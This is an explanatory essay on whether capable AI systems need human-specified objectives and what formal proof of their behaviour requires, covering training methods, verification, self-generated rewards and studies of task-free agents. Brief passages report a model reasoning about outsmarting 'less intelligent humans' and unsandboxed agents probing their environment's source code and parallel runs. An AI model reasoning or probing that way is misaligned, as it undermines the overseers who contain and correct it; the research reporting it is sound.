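# Can a capable AI system operate without a human-specified objective, and what would formal proof of its behaviour require?

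## What counts as an objective, and what counts as a proof?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Most definitions add that it does so for some objective. The member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used to specify that people define those objectives. The OECD's *What is AI?* records that in 2023 they removed the words "human-defined" and added that the objectives may be "explicit or implicit".

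The deletion leaves open whether a capable system needs an objective from people at all, or whether it could set its own, acquire one that nobody noticed, or do without. People who depend on such a system may also want a mathematical proof of what it will do, in addition to a good test record. A proof has to start from a written statement of the behaviour to be proved. That statement can be a limit the system must keep to, so a proof is possible even for a system without a stated objective. But nobody can prove that a system does "the right thing" until someone defines what that is.

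### Training as a search

Most of today's capable systems are neural networks, which are long arithmetic formulas arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of numbers A (the weights), adds a second list b, and passes the result through a simple function f, so its output is f(Ax + b). The next layer takes that output as its input. A common f, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

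The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) present two tiny networks with the same layout of two inputs, three hidden units and one output. In the first, every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and a reader can check by hand that the network computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It turns the inputs (3, 2) into 3.049, (4, 9) into 9.026 and (4, 93) into 92.79. It seems to approximate the same function, but this is hard to tell from the weights.

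Large networks resemble the second example, but they have billions of weights instead of nine, and no programmer writes those weights down. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge. Typically, the weights start out random, and the developers choose a number that measures how badly the network does on an example, such as its error in predicting the next word of a text. A program then runs the network on a batch of examples, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this an enormous number of times.

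Training is therefore a search, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it that way for systems that learn from reward. The search is for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. A programmer who wants a robot to stop at red lights writes a line of code telling it to, whereas a trainer rewards stopping and accepts whatever weights produce it. Quite different weights may produce it equally well.

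### Five things that people call an objective

Suppose a company trains a robot to carry parcels along city pavements. The company's design purpose is to deliver parcels intact without harming pedestrians. That purpose exists in the minds of the staff and perhaps in a business plan.

The engineers train the robot by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. A program awards 10 points when the robot reaches the right door and deducts 5 for a collision and a tenth of a point for every second on the road. These points are the reward. The training objective is the quantity that the learning algorithm tries to increase or decrease by adjusting the weights. Here, it is the total reward the robot can expect over a trip. Other kinds of training have a training objective but no reward. For example, the part of the robot that recognises kerbs may have learned from labelled photographs,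 with the algorithm adjusting the weights to reduce the number of photographs it labelled wrongly.

Once the robot is in service, a dispatcher tells it to take a box to 14 Mill Lane. This is its run-time task.

The learned goal is the outcome that the trained robot steers towards, whether or not anyone chose it. If every door on the training course had a lamp beside it, the robot might have learned to head for lamps. An observer could find this out by changing the circumstances. If the pavement is blocked, the robot goes round, and if the lamp is moved, the robot follows it. Behaviour that adjusts to keep bringing about the same outcome is goal-directed. As long as doors and lamps coincide, the robot's behaviour fits either goal. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) formally defines the set of goals that fit a system's training behaviour equally well.

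Researchers have often conflated different notions of an objective. In reinforcement learning, "goal" sometimes means maximising total reward and sometimes means an accomplishment like grasping a spoon, as *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes the designer, who has a purpose, from the learning agent, which receives only a signal meant to reflect that purpose. In European law, the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) similarly treat a system's objectives as internal to it and its intended purpose as external. For example, a company's virtual assistant may have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately and the purpose of helping one department with its work.

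The easiest mistake is to treat a system's reward as its goal. Reward shapes the weights during training, but that does not imply that the trained system pursues reward, or even represents it. *Scheming AIs* (2023) argues that whether a given kind of training produces a reward-seeking system is a substantive hypothesis that the structure of the training process does not settle.

There is also some disagreement about what counts as a goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the term "internally-represented goals" only for cases where a system consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured outcome. The lamp test is less strict, since it shows only that the outcome keeps recurring when conditions change, not what inside the network causes this.

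A human-specified objective is what people specify that the system should achieve, whether through the design purpose, the training signal or the instruction at run time. A goal the system learns may match what people specified, but it is not itself a human-specified objective.

### Four readings of one phrase

"Operating without a human-specified objective" can accordingly mean any of the following:

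- No person wrote the training signal. The robot's exercises and scores came, say, from another program that invented them.
- No person gives the system a task at run time. The company switches the robot on in the morning, walks away, and the robot finds something to do.
- The system pursues goals that nobody chose, like the robot that heads for lamps.
- The system pursues no goals. A route planner that returns the fastest route on request, and does nothing to see that anyone arrives, would be a modest example.

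The answer may differ for each sense of "objective", because a machine can have an objective in one sense and not in another. The lamp-seeking robot has a goal that nobody chose, although people wrote all its rewards and a dispatcher gives it an address for each trip. A language model trained only to predict text has a training objective that its developers chose, but it may have no goals of its own. Showing that all training signals come from people therefore does not show what trained systems go on to pursue.

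Official definitions do not settle the matter. The OECD holds that one can always trace a system's objective setting back to the human who began its development. But it also lists cases in which that human did not spell the objective out: it may be implicit in rules ("if the traffic light is red, stop"), implicit in training data whose contents the engineer does not fully know, or learned gradually from users. An objective can therefore be traced to people who never specified it. The engineers who built the course with the lamps are the origin of the lamp-seeking, but none of them stated it as an aim. The European Commission also allows implicit objectives that an observer deduces from a system's behaviour. This test is so broad that nearly every AI system has an objective, which makes the fourth reading false by definition, without any examination of a system's internals.

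The word "autonomous" is similarly ambiguous. Engineers mostly use it to mean acting without step-by-step supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Philosophers, following Kant, mean the capacity to give oneself the law, that is, to decide one's own goal. *Fully autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2019) compares the two senses. A self-driving car chooses its own manoeuvres, but its goal of driving safely and efficiently to a destination is fixed, so it is autonomous only in the engineers' sense. An agent that decided for itself to pursue knowledge or justice would be autonomous in the philosophers' sense.

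Running without supervision, however long, does not give a system its own objective. A delivery robot that works alone in a city for a month is still going to addresses that people gave it. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) puts both senses of autonomy, acting unsupervised and choosing objectives, on one three-level scale, with an agent that develops its own objectives at the top. This hides the fact that the two can vary separately. For example, a system might choose its own objectives and still wait for a person's approval before every action.

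Totschnig also disputes the common view that an agent could never rationally change its final goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply from computer science, discusses the gap between goals in his fuller sense and the fixed, measurable quantity that is often treated as a goal in AI systems. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous when nobody retains authority over its pursuit of its goals, wherever they came from. If the company wrote the robot's goals and then gave up every power to revoke them, the robot would count as autonomous. This definition is a sensible way to determine who is in control, but it can't be used to determine whether a system needs a human-specified objective, since the same goals count as autonomous or delegated depending on who can cancel them.

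### Testing and proof

Now suppose the engineers run 10,000 independent trial deliveries and see no failures. If the robot's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. At 95% confidence, the engineers can therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly 3 in 10,000. A robot with that rate would fail about 300 times in a million deliveries. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the engineers can't establish that from these trials. To lower the limit to one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure.

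Even this modest conclusion holds only if real deliveries resemble the trials. Ten thousand trips in dry weather can't be used to estimate how the robot will perform in snow, or against a thief who has noticed how lamps affect it and brings one. If the robot continues to learn after its release, the trial results describe an earlier version of it. The OECD notes more generally that later adaptation may invalidate assurances.

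A proof works on the formula itself. Bollig's second network is small enough to show how. Take the claim that for every pair of inputs between 0 and 10, the output lies within 1 of the larger input. There are infinitely many such pairs, so no amount of testing covers them. But each ReLU unit is either off, giving zero, or on, giving a plain weighted sum, and the switching points cut the square of possible inputs into three triangles. Inside each triangle the network's error is a flat, tilted plane, which must reach its highest and lowest values at the corners. The three triangles have five distinct corners between them:

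| Inputs | Larger input | Network's output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 10.853 | 0.853 |
| (10, 0.885) | 10 | 10.011 | 0.011 |
| (10, 10) | 10 | 9.994 | −0.006 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 10.042 | 0.042 |

The proof shows that the error never exceeds 0.853 when both inputs are between 0 and 10. Bollig's three sample outputs were all within 0.21 of the right answer, so someone relying on them might have promised a margin of 0.25, but the error at (10, 0) is larger than that. The proof does not cover inputs outside the 0 to 10 range, and for (100, 0) the network returns 107.9.

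The claim about the margin of 1 is a specification, a precise mathematical statement of the behaviour to be proved. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a system meets its specification. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles the question. In *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), this means producing either a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time.

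Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. They replace exact calculation with cautious bounds, and when the bounds are too loose they end in what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state. For example, the small network's output on the square never rises above 10.853, but a verifier that bounded each middle unit separately and added up the worst cases could conclude only that the output stays below 20.9. It could not determine whether the output ever exceeds 11.

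Soundness also applies to the formula, not to the physical robot. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits differences between a network in full-precision arithmetic and the same network as deployed, and misleads every sound verifier its authors know of. A full proof about the robot would have to cover the arithmetic of its chips and include a description of the streets.

Ngo and colleagues write in a 2025 revision of their paper that we cannot formally verify that current networks will reliably behave as intended, because the networks are effectively black boxes. Bollig is more hopeful in principle, since a network follows a precise sequence of instructions just as a program does, but he worries about how to define the intended behaviour. An image classifier is presumably correct when it recognises a dog as a dog, but defining mathematically which pictures show a dog is extremely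 hard, and anyone who could do so would probably not need the network.

Other properties are easier to write down. Engineers can require that small changes to an image do not alter its label, or that two loan applicants who differ only in sex or ethnicity get the same decision. Without settling what the delivery robot is for, they could specify that its motor command stays below walking pace whenever the sensors report a person within two metres. A verifier could not check "deliver parcels considerately" until someone specified what that means.

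## Does training always begin with an objective that people chose?

A system could lack a human-specified objective if no person had written its training signal. But in ordinary training, developers choose what to measure and which of the resulting systems to keep. Several research groups have tried to automate some of these choices, and their methods show roughly how much of the human contribution can be removed.

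### Where people make the choices

A language model begins by learning to predict text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training objective, which engineers call the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next. If p was 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if p was 0.01, it is 4.6. Training lowers the average loss. The formula contains no term for helpfulness or for any outcome in the world, but developers chose it. They also chose the text, which matters at least as much, since a model trained on cookery books would be quite different from one trained with the same formula on computer code.

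Developers then usually train the model on demonstrations, which are questions paired with reasoning and answers from human experts or a stronger AI system. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss for this stage in the same form, except that p is now the probability of the demonstrated reasoning and answer, given the question.

Reinforcement learning typically comes last, and its reward can come from several places. People may say which of two answers they prefer, and a second network then learns to predict their choices. Its predictions become the reward. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, note that such labels are subjective and expensive to collect in bulk, and that the second network becomes unreliable when training optimises too heavily for its predictions. In mathematics and programming, a program can compare the final answer with an answer key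 and award 1 or 0. People still wrote the questions and the key, although nobody judges individual answers during training.

People also make choices when they set up the training environment and when they select which trained system to use. Suppose the parcel company trained twenty robots on twenty arbitrary rewards, then used the one that delivered the most parcels. The company would have selected for delivering parcels even though none of the rewards was based on them.

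Withholding a task after training is separate from training without an objective that people chose. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes coding assistants left on a simulated island with no assigned task, but their developers had already trained them.

### Reward from surprise

Reinforcement learning normally needs someone to write a reward for each environment. Curiosity methods replace it with one general formula, in which the reward is the error of the system's own prediction. The system sees an image x, takes an action a and sees a new image x′. A network φ condenses the new image into a short list of numbers, and a predictor f tries to guess that list in advance. The reward for the step is

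r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²,

the squared distance between the guess and the result. The predictor keeps learning, so a familiar place soon yields almost no reward and the system does better by going somewhere new.

If a screen has a single pixel that turns black (0) or white (1) at random, the best guess is always 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every visit, however long the system has been watching. The error for an ordinary corridor falls towards zero as the system becomes familiar with it. A curious system that is rewarded for prediction error therefore has an incentive to stay at the screen, even though it can learn nothing there.

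In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this trap in a nine-room maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the far room. An agent with only that reward did not find the room in any trial, whereas an agent with curiosity added typically learned to reach it every time. When they added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, the curious agent learned drastically more slowly, although in some long runs it eventually reached the room consistently.

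Their main experiment trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two mazes and two simulated robot tasks. They recorded the game score but never used it in training. Using the better of two methods for condensing the image, the agent outscored random button-pressing in 75% of the Atari games. It also discovered 11 levels of Mario. When curious agents played both sides in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game emulator.

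Random play is a low standard, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse. Still, it is surprising that agents trained without the score learned to score at all. One possible reason can be seen in Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks. Each hit makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated and so harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the original wall, which the agent has seen many times and can easily predict, so it learns to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next, in which case seeking novelty and scoring points would be much the same activity. If so, the designers' objective still influenced the agent through the layout of the games.

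Burda and colleagues took some care to keep the games' goals from influencing their curiosity-driven agents. They removed the signal that marks the end of a game, because an agent rewarded only for each moment it stays alive will already score well at Breakout. But they also compared four ways of condensing the image, largely by the resulting game scores, and continued with two. A human measure of success therefore helped determine which versions of curiosity they studied further.

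### A system that writes its own exercises

Curiosity-based training removes the task-specific reward, while the Absolute Zero method of Zhao and colleagues removes the human-written problems from the last stage of training a language model. One model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and the Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. As solver, it sees part of this record and has to supply the rest, which may be the output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits a set of examples. Python checks the result.

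The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, s, over several attempts at the exercise. The proposer gets 1 − s, or nothing if the solver never succeeds, as with an impossible exercise. With eight attempts, an exercise that the solver gets right twice earns the proposer 0.75, and one that it gets right six times earns 0.25. To keep its reward from falling, the proposer therefore has to set harder exercises as the solver improves. The process can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

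Zhao and colleagues applied this to a 7-billion-weight model that already specialised in code. Its average on standard coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. However, that model had started from the general-purpose version of the same model. From that starting point, Zhao and colleagues reached 46.8, compared with 48.6 for the model trained on 57,000 curated examples. Overall, self-written exercises came close to human-written ones when training started from the general-purpose model, and did better than the available alternatives when it started from the coding model.

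Most of the improvement came from practice on exercises that the model could already write, rather than from rewarding it for inventing good ones. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but not the proposer, the general-purpose model still reached 45.4.

That ability came from pretraining on data that the method did not create, and "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to the last stage of training. Zhao and colleagues also chose the kinds of exercise, the judge and both reward formulas. They banned programs that used certain sensitive software packages or gave different outputs on different runs. One of their models, built on Llama, produced reasoning about outsmarting "less intelligent humans", and they concluded that the method still needs oversight.

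### Learning rules that a machine discovered

Even when a machine generates the training tasks, a person has written the rule for updating the weights from experience. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. (2020) observed that researchers had found such rules by hand over many years, and asked whether a program could find them instead.

By 2025, training could begin with a rule found by automated search instead of an objective that people chose. *disco rl* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describes such a search. Agents learn in many environments under a candidate rule, and the search then adjusts the rule so that agents using it collect more reward. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the discovered rule beat the hand-designed rules on Atari games and also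 worked in environments not used in the search, such as NetHack. A search over more varied environments produced a stronger rule.

The search also determined what the agents should predict about their own future, which the researchers had not specified. On inspection, some of the predictions concerned large future rewards and how varied the agent's own choices would soon be. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms With Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and Hennes (2026) propose a similar search for learning algorithms in games with several players, using a language model to rewrite the algorithms' code.

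Of the methods discussed here, this one removes the most human engineering from the learning process but the least from the objective. The search automated how the agents learned, but they still played for scores that game designers had written, and it favoured whichever rules raised those scores.

### Objectives that evolve

Habitats, from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write the objective itself. The model writes reward functions as short Python programs, each of which takes a situation, an action and the situation that followed, and returns a number. Bolouri and colleagues tested this in four simulated environments. The Card Sandbox has a deck of cards numbered 1 to 8, one place in the hand and three on the table. The other three are a cart with a hinged pole, a one-legged hopper and a running body called Cheetah. These three normally come with a task and a reward, but Bolouri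 and colleagues discarded both.

Each run starts with three or four reward programs and lasts 15 generations in the Card Sandbox or 6 in the other environments. In every generation, the system trains a fresh policy on each new reward, then scores every policy under every reward. It keeps or discards each reward and its policy as a pair. A pair survives only if its policy scores higher under its own reward than every other policy and beats random behaviour there.

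Suppose reward A is for three cards in ascending order, B for three equal cards, and C for three cards that ascend in equal steps.

| | Under reward A | Under reward B | Under reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on A | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Policy trained on B | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Policy trained on C | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Random behaviour | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rewards B and C survive, but reward A disappears because the policy trained on C is better at A than the policy trained on A. Similarly, in one of the actual runs, a policy trained on a demanding arithmetic pattern displaced the policies trained on four simpler objectives.

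The language model then refills the population in two steps. First, as Planner, it reads the table of scores, decides how many new rewards to create, chooses up to three surviving rewards as parents for each, and writes a short instruction. Then, as Mutator, it turns the instruction into code. If the code fails its checks, the Mutator gets three more attempts.

Bolouri and colleagues compared Habitats with two reduced versions of it. Direct Mutation generates variations on each survivor without a Planner, and Independent Generation generates new rewards without building on the survivors. The main measure was behavioural diversity. Each policy's rescaled scores form a profile, and diversity is the average difference between profiles, with 0 meaning that all the profiles have the same shape. Averaged over the four environments, the final population's diversity was 0.38 with Habitats, 0.22 with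 Direct Mutation and 0.16 with Independent Generation. The Habitats policies performed about as well on their own objectives as the Direct Mutation policies did on theirs.

These ratios come from three runs per environment. In the Card Sandbox, the final figures were 0.67 ± 0.20 for Habitats and 0.39 ± 0.27 for Direct Mutation, so the runs varied a great deal. Bolouri and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratios compare populations using different measures, because each method's diversity is calculated from the rewards that method generated.

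In a further test, Bolouri and colleagues compared the methods on the same ten Card Sandbox tasks, which they fixed before any evolution took place and kept out of the prompts. They drew 15 surviving policies from each run, froze them, and trained a controller to choose which one should act at each step. They then compared the controller with a policy trained from scratch on the task for 20,000 episodes. With ties counting as half a win, the Habitats controller won 47% of comparisons after 5,000 episodes of training and 62% after 10,000. Direct Mutation won 48% and 53%, so Habitats was ahead only with the longer training. Independent Generation reached 47% after 10,000 episodes.

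The advantage is smaller than it sounds. On five of the ten tasks, the Habitats controller and its opponent both finished with an average score of 10. Some of the "unseen" tasks also closely resembled objectives that evolution had already produced, such as three matching cards, or two matching cards around a different one. A varied library is partly meant to provide this overlap, but the overlap makes the test easier. The comparison also leaves out the training needed to build the library. The 15 frozen policies alone took 300,000 episodes to train, at 20,000 each. If each new task saved 10,000 episodes, the library would have to serve 30 tasks to make up for that training, and more if we count the policies that died along the way.

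Its designers still made many of the choices. They built the environments and wrote the survival rule, the training procedure and the measures given to the Planner, which they told to explore more boldly when diversity was low. They also told the language model that objectives should be "SIMPLE and interesting" and gave it examples. The prompt for Cheetah lists running backward as one example, although Bolouri and colleagues present a backward gallop in Cheetah as their clearest case of a behaviour that emerged without a target. The prompt for the hopper includes the suggestion to hop as high as possible, and one run produced a reward named The Pogo Stick. Other objectives look more original. One required the cart to cruise along with its pole hanging straight down, a position that designers of this task normally treat as failure.

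### Does specification only move up a level?

In all four methods a machine took over something that people used to write, and people wrote something more general in its place.

| Method | What the machine supplies | What people still write |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | The reward at each step, from its own prediction errors | The formula for that reward, and the environments |
| Self-written exercises | The problems | The kinds of problem, the checker and both reward formulas |
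| Discovered learning rules | The rule for changing the weights | The environments and their scores |
| Evolved reward programs | The rewards | The survival rule, the prompts and the environments |

To test whether human specification ever disappears or just moves up a level, we should count only choices that state what the system is to achieve. Somebody has to write the program that starts the training, so if every human choice counted as specification, the claim that it never disappears could hardly be false.

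By that stricter standard, the four methods differ. With the discovered learning rules, the objective is still the game scores. The self-written exercises also have a definite aim, being right about what Python programs do. Curiosity has an aim too, but it isn't specific to Pong or Mario. The survival rule in Habitats specifies no outcome, and a reward for crawling and a reward for jumping on the spot both satisfied it. The designers' guidance about outcomes is in the prompts, mostly as suggestions.

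So specification does move up a level, but the higher-level specification reveals less about what the system will do. Someone who reads the parcel robot's points table has a fair idea of what the robot will try to do, even allowing for the lamps, but nobody could predict a belly-down crawl from the survival rule. An engineer might therefore prove that every surviving policy outscores its rivals under its own reward and still not know whether a robot running one is safe to stand next to. However, the evolved objectives are a few lines of readable code, unlike a goal hidden in a network's weights, so a person can inspect them and reject the bad ones. Bolouri and colleagues recommend human approval before any real-world use.

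The remaining human part might shrink to almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model might also learn how to turn its proposals into valid tasks. A developer could similarly ask a language model to write the survival rule and cut the prompts down to a request for something interesting. The content would then have to come from the language model, which got much of it from text that people wrote for other reasons. A result in Habitats hints that the language model already supplies some of the content. When Bolouri and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash with Gemini 4 Argon in the Card Sandbox and kept the same prompts, final diversity was 62% higher. Such objectives would still come from people, as the lamp-seeking came from the engineers, but nobody would have specified them.

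### The comparison with evolution

Natural selection produced capable, goal-directed creatures without anyone specifying an objective. Organisms that left more descendants became more common. Biologists summarise this with a number called fitness, but nothing in nature calculates that number or uses it as a target.

If blind selection can produce an animal that stalks its prey, then goal-directed behaviour does not require a designer, and a human-specified objective can't be a logical precondition for capability. It does not follow that existing training methods work without human choices. Bolouri and colleagues wrote the survival rule in Habitats, and they would have got different creatures if they had instead kept the rewards whose policies used the least energy. Novelty search, an older family of evolutionary methods that Burda and colleagues describe, drops the fitness score and rewards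 whatever differs from what came before, but its programmers still define what counts as different.

An engineer could imitate natural evolution more closely by building a simulated world in which programs copy themselves imperfectly and compete for memory, and then leaving it alone. She would choose the world's physics without stating anything the programs should achieve. If something capable evolved there, its training would have had no human-specified objective, even on the strict count. None of the systems described above arose this way, and natural evolution took billions of years and a whole planet to produce something capable.

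The engineer also faces a practical obstacle that more computing power would not remove. She presumably wants something from her world, and once she keeps its useful inhabitants, she is selecting for her own purposes. Breeders did much the same when they turned wolves into sheepdogs without writing an objective for the wolf. Developers nearly always check that a system does something people want before they sell or deploy it.

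## What does a capable system do when nobody gives it a task?

People can shape every part of a system's training and still give it no task afterwards. A language model does nothing until a program sends it text, and it stops once it has finished its reply. To observe a model without a task, researchers have to build an agent around it, meaning a program that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it writes and shows it the results. Since 2025, several groups have run such agents without giving them a task.

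### Eighteen runs with no assignment

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested six leading models of the time, running each model three times for ten cycles. In every cycle, the model could write, save and search notes, and send messages to a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply. The text the model wrote at the end of one cycle was its starting input for the next. Its standing instructions included "You have no external task and can do what you want."

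Szeider found three patterns. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project and carried it out in stages. In four, it experimented on its own behaviour, and in the remaining seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

| Model | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Project | Project | Project |
| o3 | Project | Project | Project |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Philosophy | Philosophy | Philosophy |
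| Claude Sonnet 4 | Philosophy | Self-experiment | Self-experiment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Philosophy | Self-experiment | Philosophy |
| Grok 4 | Philosophy | Self-experiment | Project |

Some of the projects were quite elaborate. One o3 agent started by recalling what it knew about how ants mark good routes with scent. It then proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, designed a route-finding algorithm that used it, analysed a two-path case mathematically and wrote a simulation in Python. It couldn't run the code, so it traced through the program by reasoning and listed four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by rereading its notes instead, and recorded the failed prediction as a discovery about itself.

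The table suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal, since three of the six never varied. But three runs are few, and Szeider used settings that leave little to chance in the model's choice of words, which tends to make repeated runs alike. (Grok 4 had the lowest possible setting and still produced all three patterns, so this can't be the whole explanation.)

The operator also had some influence. The operator told the Gemini agent that the purpose was to observe what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it. After the operator mentioned being mortal, an Opus agent ended its run with the thought that finite things have more meaning. The Opus and Sonnet agents sent about eight messages per run, whereas the o3 agents sent fewer than one on average. So the agents that wrote most about themselves also talked most with the operator, and either behaviour could have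 encouraged the other.

No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is mildly reassuring, although the agents had only notes and messages to work with, which gave them few ways to cause trouble. Szeider thinks training on human writing most plausibly explains all three patterns, and does not take them as signs of self-awareness.

### Thirty hours on an island

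Cloos and colleagues gave their agents a simulated body on an island with no score and no way to win. The island has platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire, and contains twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents were copies of Claude Code, an ordinary coding assistant, running the model Claude Opus 4.7. They read their surroundings as a list of positions and shapes, and acted through six commands, including Jump, Place and Throw.

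Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours alone on their own copy of the island. Every hour, a program put the objects back and cleared each agent's conversation, but the agent kept its files, which included a diary and a collection of techniques.

The agents stacked towers, climbed, laid out stars and letters on the ground, and bowled the rock at cubes arranged as pins. They all started in the same conditions but soon did different things. Eight reached the top of the Spire, one in the second hour and another in the thirtieth. Agent 12 never climbed onto any platform. It spent most of its time drawing on the ground with cubes, choosing a new subject each hour, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat.

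Some agents applied standards that nobody had set. Agent 10 celebrated fifty rounds of juggling with two cubes, then noticed that all fifty had taken 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. Its program had been catching each cube again just after releasing it. The agent discarded the record and tried again under stricter rules.

Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour has the characteristics of play because the agents invented rules, returned to old activities in new forms, pretended that objects were something else, and dropped goals readily. They do not claim that the agents enjoyed it.

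Cloos and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything by giving each one an hour on a fresh island with an explicit goal. They set the same goals for 13 agents with blank memory files. Both groups used the same model weights, so any difference had to come from the files.

| Goal for the hour | After 30 hours on the island | With no experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five cubes high | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
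| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but two agents reached only 4 cubes | Similar scores, all above 4 cubes |

Twelve cubes are only enough for two towers of five. To build more, an agent has to discover that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes, and almost all the experienced agents had discovered this.

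Cloos and colleagues then edited the memory files to check that the notes caused the improvement. When they erased every mention of the cube-making trick from Agent 2's files, the agent went from six towers to two, and its scores on the other three goals did not change. Agent 1 had noted that a cube thrown in mid-jump flies much higher. Without that note, it needed 19 minutes to land a cube on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. The island's designers had not known this throw was possible, because a coding model had added the rule behind it while writing the simulator.

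The same method exposed false beliefs. Agent 7 had a note in its files that placing cubes on top of each other was unreliable and that towers should be built by throwing. It built poor towers, but when the experimenters erased this note, its score for the tallest tower rose significantly. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that jumping barely lifts the body and had advised its future self not to waste time on climbing, although other agents regularly climbed by jumping. A mistaken note can therefore limit what an agent tries as well as how well it performs.

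The edits covered only three selected agents, with five trials per goal for each version, so they show that these notes mattered but not how common such effects are. The main comparison was with inexperienced agents that had never seen the island, so it shows only that 30 hours there were useful. To test whether letting agents choose their own activities is a good use of that time, the experimenters would need a third group that spent it on assigned exercises.

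### How much direction remained?

The island agents had no task, but a file called SOUL.md described them as naturally curious agents who got bored easily and loved exploring. An agent that explores after reading this may just be following instructions.

Cloos and colleagues tested this by running five more agents without the file and with a much shorter general prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, which is fairly good evidence that the persona was not the main cause. But these agents still received the blank memory files, with instructions to record reusable techniques and a suggestion to mark each claim as verified or as a hypothesis and note what would confirm or refute it. Some of the agents' scientific manner may have come from these instructions.

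Changing the model made a much bigger difference. Cloos and colleagues ran five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, all with the curious persona. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, no Kimi agent reported laying a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. Each model ran inside a different coding assistant, which may account for part of the gap. Still, the results agree with Szeider's that what an agent does without a task depends heavily on its model, and the curious persona did not make up for the difference.

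Anthropic's own models also differed. A language model rated episodes of play from the first ten hours, and agents running Opus 4.7 accumulated about five times the score of agents running the smaller Haiku 4.5. The score is a total over all episodes, so an agent could score higher by doing more, but the result still suggests that more capable models do not need more prompting to find something to do. The agents' curiosity also differs from the training reward called curiosity, because their weights did not change on the island and no program rewarded them for novelty.

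The loop also directed the agents. They often ended their turn as if they had finished, and each time a program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Some agents answered with a single full stop and did nothing for a while. When Cloos and colleagues ran the conversation without hourly resets, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The thirty hours of activity were therefore partly due to the program that kept restarting the agents.

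Sandboxing, which confines agents to a sealed-off part of the computer, also affected what they did. In early runs without it, agents with no task did not always keep their attention on the toys provided. Some read their environment's source code, and others found parallel runs and started interacting with them. Some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment.

A less capable model needed much more help. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) told a model with about 4 billion weights to propose its own tasks and then solve them. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for special kinds of number, all common exercises in the text such models learn from. It explored its files only if the prompt encouraged this, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly. If it did not record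 that it had finished a task, it was likely to set itself the same task again.

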